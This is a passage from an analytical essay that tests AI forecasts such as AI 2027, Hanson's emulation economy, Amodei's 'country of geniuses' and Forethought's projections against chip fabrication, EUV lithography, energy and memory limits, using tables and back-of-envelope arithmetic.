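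Epoch AI correctly identified packaging and HBM as the first limits, but packaging grew faster than it expected. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity rose by about 160 per cent in 2024 and 90 per cent in 2025. Other analysts were further off. Creative Strategies raised its estimate of CoWoS capacity in 2025 from 25,000–30,000 wafers a month to more than 80,000, according to its *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*.

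The study's assumed AI share of wafers also looks too low. Epoch AI thought it plausible that NVIDIA would outbid companies such as Apple for wafers, but left this out of its main forecast. By 2026 more than half of TSMC's 3-nanometre output was going to AI. The growth in total wafers is harder to check, because Epoch AI's starting estimate ranged from 100,000 to 330,000 a month.

In the study's median case for 2030, one company could use 100 million H100-equivalents to train a single model. If that company owned a quarter of the world's chips and used 80 per cent of them for training, the world would need 500 million. The stock was 20 million at the end of 2025, so it would have to multiply by 1.9 each year. It tripled in 2025, so the median case is still achievable and may be too low.

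### A million robots a month

In 2028 in the race ending, the United States and China open special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive most regulations. The zones produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. Output grows faster in the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain starts buying car plants in February 2028. AI 2027 calculates that converting 10 per cent of American car plants would yield about 100,000 robots a month. Projected output reaches a million a month by the middle of the year, counting vehicles and factory equipment as well as humanoids.

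Neither ending gives a figure for chip production, but the robots' chip needs can be estimated. A million robots a month is 12 million a year. The estimate assumes that each carries one processor of 400 square millimetres, the size of one of Huawei's Ascend 950 dies. A wafer has room for 143 of these, and about 96 would work in a mature process, so the robots would need 125,000 wafers a year. That is less than 4 per cent of the world's 2025 output at 3 to 5 nanometres, and older fabs could make many of the chips.

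Large AI models in data centres would also direct the robots. Binder assumes that a server with eight chips can do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. At that rate, 12 million robots would need fewer than a million data-centre chips. Even if they needed ten times as many, a stock of 100 million H100-equivalents would be enough.

Mechanical parts are a more serious problem. If all 12 million robots were simple humanoids, they would need about 24 times as many precision gears as the world makes in a year. Robot output in the scenario also takes less than a year to pass the level that Denain and Rivière thought plausible after three years, although the scenario includes simpler machines and has superintelligence designing them.

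### Chip supply after 2027

In AI 2027, the robot economy doubles in about a year, or faster while it can still buy goods from the human economy. The table shows how closely computing power would keep up with that growth at Dean's slower rates for the years after 2027, in which chip production grows by a factor of 1.25 a year and chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year. The table ignores chips that wear out.

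| Million H100-equivalents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 60 | 101 | 171 | 288 |
| Stock at year's end | 100 | 201 | 372 | 660 |
| Stock if it doubled every year | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |

Computing power almost keeps up with yearly doubling until 2030, even without fabs ordered by superintelligence, because output in 2027 is already large compared with the stock. ASML's plans also allow chip production to grow by roughly 1.25 times a year. If ASML makes 110 EUV machines a year from 2028, the EUV fleet will grow by about 26 per cent in 2028 and 21 per cent in 2029.

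However, Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect growth to keep speeding up. AI 2027 describes economic growth accelerating by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years, which would take an economy from doubling every 20 years to doubling every seven or eight months. If computing power had to grow at that rate from the end of 2027, the stock would need to reach about 900 million by the end of 2029, more than twice the figure in the table. The robots would then need more efficient software or many more chips.

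New fabs could supply few of those chips in time. The table adds up construction, the production ramp, and two to three months for testing and packaging. The row for robot crews uses the earlier rough estimate of 6 to 11 months for construction.

| Source of extra chips | Time from start to finished processors | Latest start for chips in January 2030 | First chips if started in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
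| New fab in Taiwan, at today's pace | Just under 3 years | Early 2027 | End of 2030 |
| New fab built by robots | 14–22 months | March to November 2028 | April to December 2029 |
| Factories to make ten times as many EUV machines | About 4.5 years | Mid-2025 | Summer 2032 |

At today's pace, builders would have to start the fabs in early 2027, months before the scenario's AI becomes superintelligent. Robots could build them in time if enough robots were ready by mid-2028, but the fabs would also need EUV machines. ASML has already told customers it can't meet demand in 2028, so more fabs would mostly spread the same machines over more buildings.

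Superintelligence could still get more chips from the existing machines by improving yields, cutting the number of EUV passes and writing better control software. But a tenfold increase in lithography capacity wouldn't produce chips until 2032, two years after AI takes over in the race ending.

The race ending also requires a large one-off supply of chips. In 2029 the United States and China replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one that runs on new hardware. In the scenario, American companies own about 70 per cent of the world's computing power, or 140 million H100-equivalents, at the end of 2028. Replacing that much would take about ten months of the world's chip output in 2029, and replacing China's share would take nearly all the rest of that year's output. This is feasible if the new chips use an existing manufacturing process, but it would leave almost nothing for growth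 in computing power that year.

None of this makes the later phase impossible, though much of it would be extremely fast. A footnote in AI 2027 is harder to reconcile with the rest of the scenario. It gives OpenBrain's project 100 million H100-equivalents in September 2027, but Dean gives the leading company about 12 million at that point, and the whole world reaches 100 million only at the end of the year. The footnote uses the larger number to explain how a new model could train in about three weeks. With 12 million, the same training would take almost six months.

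The other problem is the timing of a new chip. Dean expects the leading company to run its AI researchers mostly on specialised chips from early 2027, and AI to automate the design of such chips that year. But a processor in use by the end of March 2027 would have entered the fab by October 2026, before the scenario's superhuman programmers arrive in March and could help design it.

### Car plants and chip fabs

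AI 2027 uses the Second World War as a precedent for its robot factories. Car plants switched to making planes and tanks, and suppliers redirected materials from consumer goods to weapons. The scenario's conversion goes about five times faster, which AI 2027 calls a reasonable but very uncertain guess. It acknowledges that nobody has converted assembly lines this fast before, but argues that nearly a million superintelligences could guide workers individually by phone and track every delivery. It also cites, with great caution, a claim by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time.

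American production in World War II is a reasonable precedent for robots. Fighter production grew 2.8 times a year during the war. A car plant already has a large building, power, presses, welding robots and people who know how to assemble heavy machines. Much of that is useful for making robots, and the other equipment needed is fairly ordinary.

A car plant would be almost useless for making chips because it has no cleanroom or vibration-free floor, and its machines can't work to within a few nanometres. The only factories that manufacturers can quickly convert to make AI chips are other chip fabs, and Dean's forecast to 2027 already counts on much of that conversion. America's wartime synthetic rubber industry, which took four years to build almost from nothing, is a better guide to how long a large expansion of lithography might take.

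The scenario's other comparison has a similar weakness. AI 2027 estimates that Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons, so a robot economy might reproduce itself in less than a year. A large fab contains about 1.4 million tonnes of concrete. If it makes 100,000 wafers a month at about 130 grams each, it produces around 150 tonnes a year and would take roughly 10,000 years to match its own weight. Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make, so this figure doesn't mean that fabs multiply that slowly. The same objection applies to the car plant, which makes cars rather than the machinery needed to build them.

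### Why the scenario depends so little on new fabs

Factory lead times matter less in AI 2027 than in many forecasts because AI becomes superintelligent before it has to build anything. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build factories, in his Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. If both were strong, AI would improve a little, automate a few more chip factories, use their chips to improve again, and take decades to transform the economy. In the scenario, better software instead makes AI superintelligent on chips from existing fabs, so slow construction delays the robot economy but not superintelligence.

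The scenario's dates therefore depend far more on the software forecast than on the chip forecast. *Compute Forecast* supports the claim that the chips will exist, but it can't show that 100 million H100-equivalents are enough for superintelligence.

The slower scenario *A 2032 takeoff story* makes lithography more important. In it, China starts 15 years behind ASML and develops its machines at twice ASML's historical speed. At that rate, China would need seven and a half years to reach the level ASML had at the start.

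Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median for the intelligence explosion had already shifted from 2027 to 2028 when the scenario came out, although he still thought 2027 the most likely single year. By early 2026, his median for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. The comparable milestone in the scenario comes in March 2027.

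A later date would make it easier to supply chips for the robot phase. If superintelligence followed nine months after that milestone, as it does in the scenario, it would arrive in early 2029. By then the world would have about twice as much computing power as at the end of 2027, and about a quarter more EUV machines. ASML would also be close to opening its second campus.

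## Claims about vast digital populations

In AI 2027, superintelligence runs on chips from existing fabs. Other forecasts treat AI systems as a population of millions, billions or even trillions of digital minds. Whether fabs could make enough chips for them depends on how much computing each mind needs and how fast it runs.

### Hanson, Amodei and Forethought

The economist Robin Hanson expects brain emulations to be the first machines that can replace most workers. An emulation is a computer model of one person's brain, built from a detailed scan, that behaves as that person would. Its owner could copy it like any other software. Hanson expects many billions of emulations, perhaps trillions, mostly in a few hot, dense cities of computer racks and cooling pipes. He thinks this could happen within about a century. He expects the economy would then double every month or so, mainly because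 the number of emulations would grow that fast.

Hanson's earlier estimates were a little slower. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) cites two of Hanson's papers from 1998, one with a doubling time of some months and the other with a range from a month to a year.

Hanson partly relies on economic history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which he wrote in 2008, he estimates that human economies doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold and then 60-fold. He concludes that another jump of this size would make the economy double in "a week to a month", but his figures give a slower result:

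15 years ÷ 250 ≈ 3 weeks

15 years ÷ 60 ≈ 3 months

Two jumps are also very little evidence for a third. On hardware, the article assumes only that emulations would become cheap, with the first costing billions of dollars and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. It doesn't estimate how many chips factories could make.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could arrive as early as 2026. Each genius would be an AI model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The computers that trained the model could then run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based the number of copies on the size of computing cluster he expected by about 2027.

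In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei suggested imagining advanced AI as a country of 50 million people who take ten mental actions for every one of ours. He wrote in another essay that such a country was likely if AI kept improving with scale for only another year or two.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects growth rates. It estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5 times a year and that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together these could increase the "AI population" 25-fold each year. The essay imagines starting with 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts, and passing the world's roughly ten million human researchers and then all eight billion people. The table shows how long that would take at three growth rates:

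| Growth in a year | From 100,000 to 10 million | From 100,000 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 25 times (the current trend) | 1.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 5 times (Forethought's conservative case) | 2.9 years | 7 years |
| 2.5 times (more computing power only) | 5 years | 12 years |

Forethought measures research effort by how many human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. One very capable AI could count as hundreds of people, so Forethought's figures are not necessarily numbers of separate minds.

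For the decade from 2025, Forethought assumes that computing power for running AI grows 10,000-fold. With better training and software as well, total research effort grows by a factor of 10<sup>11</sup>, or 10<sup>17</sup> if AI speeds up its own software development. (The essay's text gives 10<sup>16</sup> for the faster case, and its table 10<sup>17</sup>.)

### How many minds a gigawatt can run

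*The AI industrial explosion* gives figures for roughly converting chips to minds. Binder assumes that a server with eight AI chips does 30 petaFLOP/s, or 30 thousand trillion operations a second, and draws 12 kilowatts. He uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 1 petaFLOP/s is probably enough to match what a brain does, given the right software.

One gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so:

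1,000,000 ÷ 12 × 30 ≈ 2.5 million minds

These minds would work around the clock. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 2.5 million minds could work as many hours as 11 million employees.

Patel's maximum for 2030 is 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, enough for 500 million new minds a year. At that rate, a billion minds would take two years and a trillion would take 2,000 years.

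To make enough chips for a trillion minds in a single year, the industry would have to double its output 11 times. It would need about 1.4 million EUV machines of the same speed instead of 700. If output started at 200 gigawatts and doubled every year, the total produced would be enough for a trillion minds after about 10 years, or about 19 if output doubled every two years.

The answer changes enormously with the computing power that each mind needs. Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, from 0.01 to 100 petaFLOP/s:

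| PetaFLOP/s per mind | Minds per gigawatt | New minds a year from 200 gigawatts | Time to a billion | Time to a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 250 million | 50 billion | 1 week | 20 years |
| 0.1 | 25 million | 5 billion | 10 weeks | 200 years |
| 1 | 2.5 million | 500 million | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 10 | 250,000 | 50 million | 20 years | 20,000 years |
| 100 | 25,000 | 5 million | 200 years | 200,000 years |

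Going from the bottom row to the top has the same effect as doubling chip production 13 times. This uncertainty is far larger than any disagreement about how many machines ASML can build.

Language models in 2026 may be near the top of the table. A model does roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. If it uses 100 billion parameters and produces 100 tokens a second, it needs:

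2 × 100 billion × 100 = 20 trillion operations a second, or 0.02 petaFLOP/s

But a model that uses this little computing may not be able to do everything a person can, or may need to produce a huge number of tokens to do it. Emulations could need much more computing than the table suggests, because Carlsmith's figure is for matching the brain's abilities, which might take far less than simulating every neuron.

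### Overhead and memory

The figure of 2.5 million minds per gigawatt assumes that all the power goes to servers and that every chip always runs at its rated speed. If cooling and other equipment raised the power per server from 12 to 15 kilowatts, a gigawatt would run 2 million minds. If the chips also reached only 40 per cent of their rated speed, the gigawatt would run 800,000, and 200 gigawatts would add 160 million minds a year.

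Newer chips would make up for much of this loss. Patel's 200-gigawatt figure is for Rubin chips, which he says do 2.5 to 5 times as many 16-bit operations as Blackwell chips, though each one also draws more power.

Memory can limit the number of copies a server runs more tightly than arithmetic does. Eight chips with 288 gigabytes each give a server about 2,300 gigabytes. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, leaving 1,300 for the working memory of all its copies. Thirty copies would each get about 43 gigabytes, which is probably plenty.

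The less compute-intensive model needs only 0.02 petaFLOP/s per copy, so the server can do enough arithmetic for 1,500 copies. But if each copy needs 10 gigabytes of working memory, only 130 will fit. A gigawatt would then run about 11 million copies instead of 125 million.

These figures also depend on the copies sharing one set of parameters. If every mind had its own trillion parameters, a server could hold only two, and 200 gigawatts of chips would add about 33 million minds a year. Patel's interviewer suggests that a human brain may hold petabytes of information, although Patel makes fun of the idea. If each mind needed one petabyte in fast memory, each would fill more than 400 servers, and a gigawatt of chips could hold only about 190 minds. Much of that information could probably sit in cheaper storage if the mind rarely needed it.

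### Copies, speed and distinct minds

A population figure can refer to the number of running copies, the amount of work they do, or the number of distinct minds. A data centre that can run 1,000 minds at human speed could use the same computing power to run 100 minds at ten times that speed, or ten at 100 times.

Speed helps when each step of a job depends on the one before. A mind running at ten times human speed can finish ten months of reasoning in one month, which ten slower copies may not be able to do. It would still wait just as long for a test wafer.

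A million copies of one AI model would also start with the same knowledge and skills because they have the same training, even if each works on a different task. Amodei suggests that companies might train some groups of copies further in particular skills. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of about a thousand unusually productive people. Copies of the same person would share memories up to the moment of copying and then have different experiences.

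Hanson's typical emulation runs at about 1,000 times human speed, and he assumes the cost of running one rises in proportion to its speed. A billion of them would therefore need as much computing as a trillion minds at human speed. At 1 petaFLOP/s per human-speed mind, they would draw about 400 terawatts, more than 20 times the world's current energy use of roughly 18 terawatts. A billion retired emulations running at a thousandth of human speed would need only 0.4 gigawatts for their arithmetic, but each would use as much memory as a fast one.

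Amodei's 50 million geniuses would need 20 gigawatts to run at human speed if each used 1 petaFLOP/s. If running ten times faster took ten times the computing, they would need 200 gigawatts, a full year of output at Patel's maximum. But AI models already read and write 10 to 100 times faster than people, as Amodei notes, and the 0.02 petaFLOP/s in the example above includes that speed. At 0.02 petaFLOP/s each, the arithmetic for all 50 million would take less than half a gigawatt.

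### More minds from the same chips

If models become cheaper to run, existing chips can support more digital minds. Forethought reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens at its release in late 2022. By March 2025, a faster model with a better score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in less than three years.

This is good evidence that running a model of fixed ability gets cheaper quickly, but weaker evidence that the cost of an expert-level mind will also fall tenfold every year. Prices reflect competition as well as computing costs, and developers may find it easier to do well on a particular exam than to match the older model at everything. *The industrial explosion* gives slower rates, with the efficiency of AI algorithms doubling in a year or less and the computing power a dollar buys doubling about every two years. Together, these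 rates mean that the effective computing power a dollar buys grows at least 2.8 times a year.

The best models have improved without becoming more expensive to run. Patel said in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-4 and cheaper to serve, because it uses fewer parameters for each token. An H100 can therefore produce more tokens with the newer model. But customers mostly choose the best model available, so companies use many of their chips to run better models instead of more copies of old ones.

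Better chips also increase the possible digital population without new fabs. According to Patel, NVIDIA triples or quadruples performance about every two years while raising the price by 50 to 100 per cent. Each time, a dollar therefore buys 1.5 to 2.7 times as much performance.

A company can use faster chips to run more copies or to run each copy faster. In the second case, the AI does more work without adding more minds. Amodei says that so far, larger models have slowed AI down about as much as better chips have sped it up.

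At Forethought's 25-fold yearly growth, the AI population doubles every 2.6 months, while the computing power behind it doubles every nine months. If fabs stopped making AI chips, the population could still grow tenfold a year as long as efficiency kept improving at the same rate.

Efficiency probably has a limit, though nobody knows where it is. To run a trillion minds on one year's output of 200 gigawatts, developers would have to cut the computing per mind 2,000-fold from Carlsmith's central estimate, to one-twentieth of the bottom of his range. At a tenfold gain every year, they would get there in a little over three years, so there is good reason to doubt that the trend can last much longer for minds as capable as people.

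### Millions are already possible

Existing chips could run the number of copies in Amodei's forecast. An H100 does about 1 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 2 in 8-bit. Carlsmith's central estimate is 1 petaFLOP/s per mind, so the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run 20 to 40 million minds.

One company could run millions of digital minds. In March 2026, Patel expected Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts by the end of the year, counting chips that cloud companies use to serve its models, and OpenAI to have slightly more. Five gigawatts would run about 12 million minds at human speed, or 1.2 million at ten times human speed. Running a million at 100 times human speed would take 40 gigawatts, so reaching the top of Amodei's speed range with five gigawatts would require models that use less computing than Carlsmith's estimate.

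Running fifty million minds would take all of the roughly 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. That is too much for one company that year, but the world's fabs can make enough chips to use that much power. The arrival of the country of geniuses on time therefore depends mostly on whether anyone can build a model that capable.

### Billions depend on compute per mind

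Eight billion minds at 1 petaFLOP/s each would need 3,200 gigawatts of chips, or 16 years of production at Patel's maximum for 2030. At 0.01 petaFLOP/s, they would need only 32 gigawatts, about two months of production.

Forethought's figure of 10,000-fold growth in computing power looks too high for fabs alone to support by 2035. AI's share of leading-edge wafers could rise about eightfold from its 2025 level. The EUV fleet would grow about ninefold in ten years if it kept expanding by 25 per cent a year. If chips improved 1.35-fold a year, as Dean assumed for AI 2027, they would be 20 times better after ten years. Multiplied together, these factors give about 1,400-fold growth in the computing power produced each year, assuming that memory and packaging keep up.

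That is a seventh of what Forethought assumes, though more than the 1,000-fold growth in its conservative case. The shortfall has little effect on the projection, because at 25-fold growth a year it delays any given population by only about seven months. By contrast, if efficiency stopped improving, growth would drop to 2.5-fold a year, and getting from 100,000 researchers to eight billion would take almost nine years longer.

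### Doubling the hardware every month

Hanson does explain how factories could keep up. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he writes that factories can already double physical capital in "a few weeks to a few months". He thinks growth is slow today because extra machines are of little use without extra workers, and people take decades to raise and train. If factories could make workers, this limit would disappear.

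Economists call this an AK model:

**output = A × K**

*K* is the capital stock, which now includes the machines that do the work, and *A* is how much a unit of capital produces in a year.

The formula is reasonable for a fully automated economy, but monthly doubling requires a very high *A*. Capital that doubles every month grows at a continuous rate of 8.3 a year, so each dollar of capital would have to produce more than $8 of new capital a year. In American manufacturing, a dollar of capital produces about 48 cents of value a year. Even Binder's fastest case has a doubling time of six months.

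Hanson gives no source for his figure of weeks or months. It may be right for a single factory that buys most of its parts, since such a factory can quickly produce goods worth as much as its own equipment. It is much less believable for a whole supply chain, because the suppliers have to double too.

Chips are an especially hard case because a processor takes 23 to 32 weeks to make. An economy that doubles every month grows 39-fold to 160-fold in that time, so fabs would have to start that many times more chips than they finished. Even without queues, a wafer would spend five or six weeks in the fab, which is longer than one doubling.

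Building the fabs would be a bigger problem. By the earlier rough estimate, a fab built by robots would take at least 14 months to deliver its first processors. To double chip production every month, builders would have to start about 16,000 fabs for every one that began delivering in the same month. Sustaining that growth would require chips that can be made in days, on machines that other machines can build within weeks.

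Hanson's article for IEEE Spectrum dismisses radical nanotechnology as a cause of faster growth because it would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was then less than 10 per cent of the American economy. That argument is good while labour is scarce but fails once machines supply the labour. Hanson's forecast would probably need a manufacturing method about as different from today's as radical nanotechnology is. He allows a century for emulations to arrive, so the record of today's fabs isn't enough to rule out such a method.

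Energy might keep up. Binder calculates that solar power designed for rapid copying could double in about ten days to a month, given abundant robot labour and some technologies that companies have not yet scaled up. But he warns that silicon chips and robots need much longer supply chains and could slow growth more than energy does.
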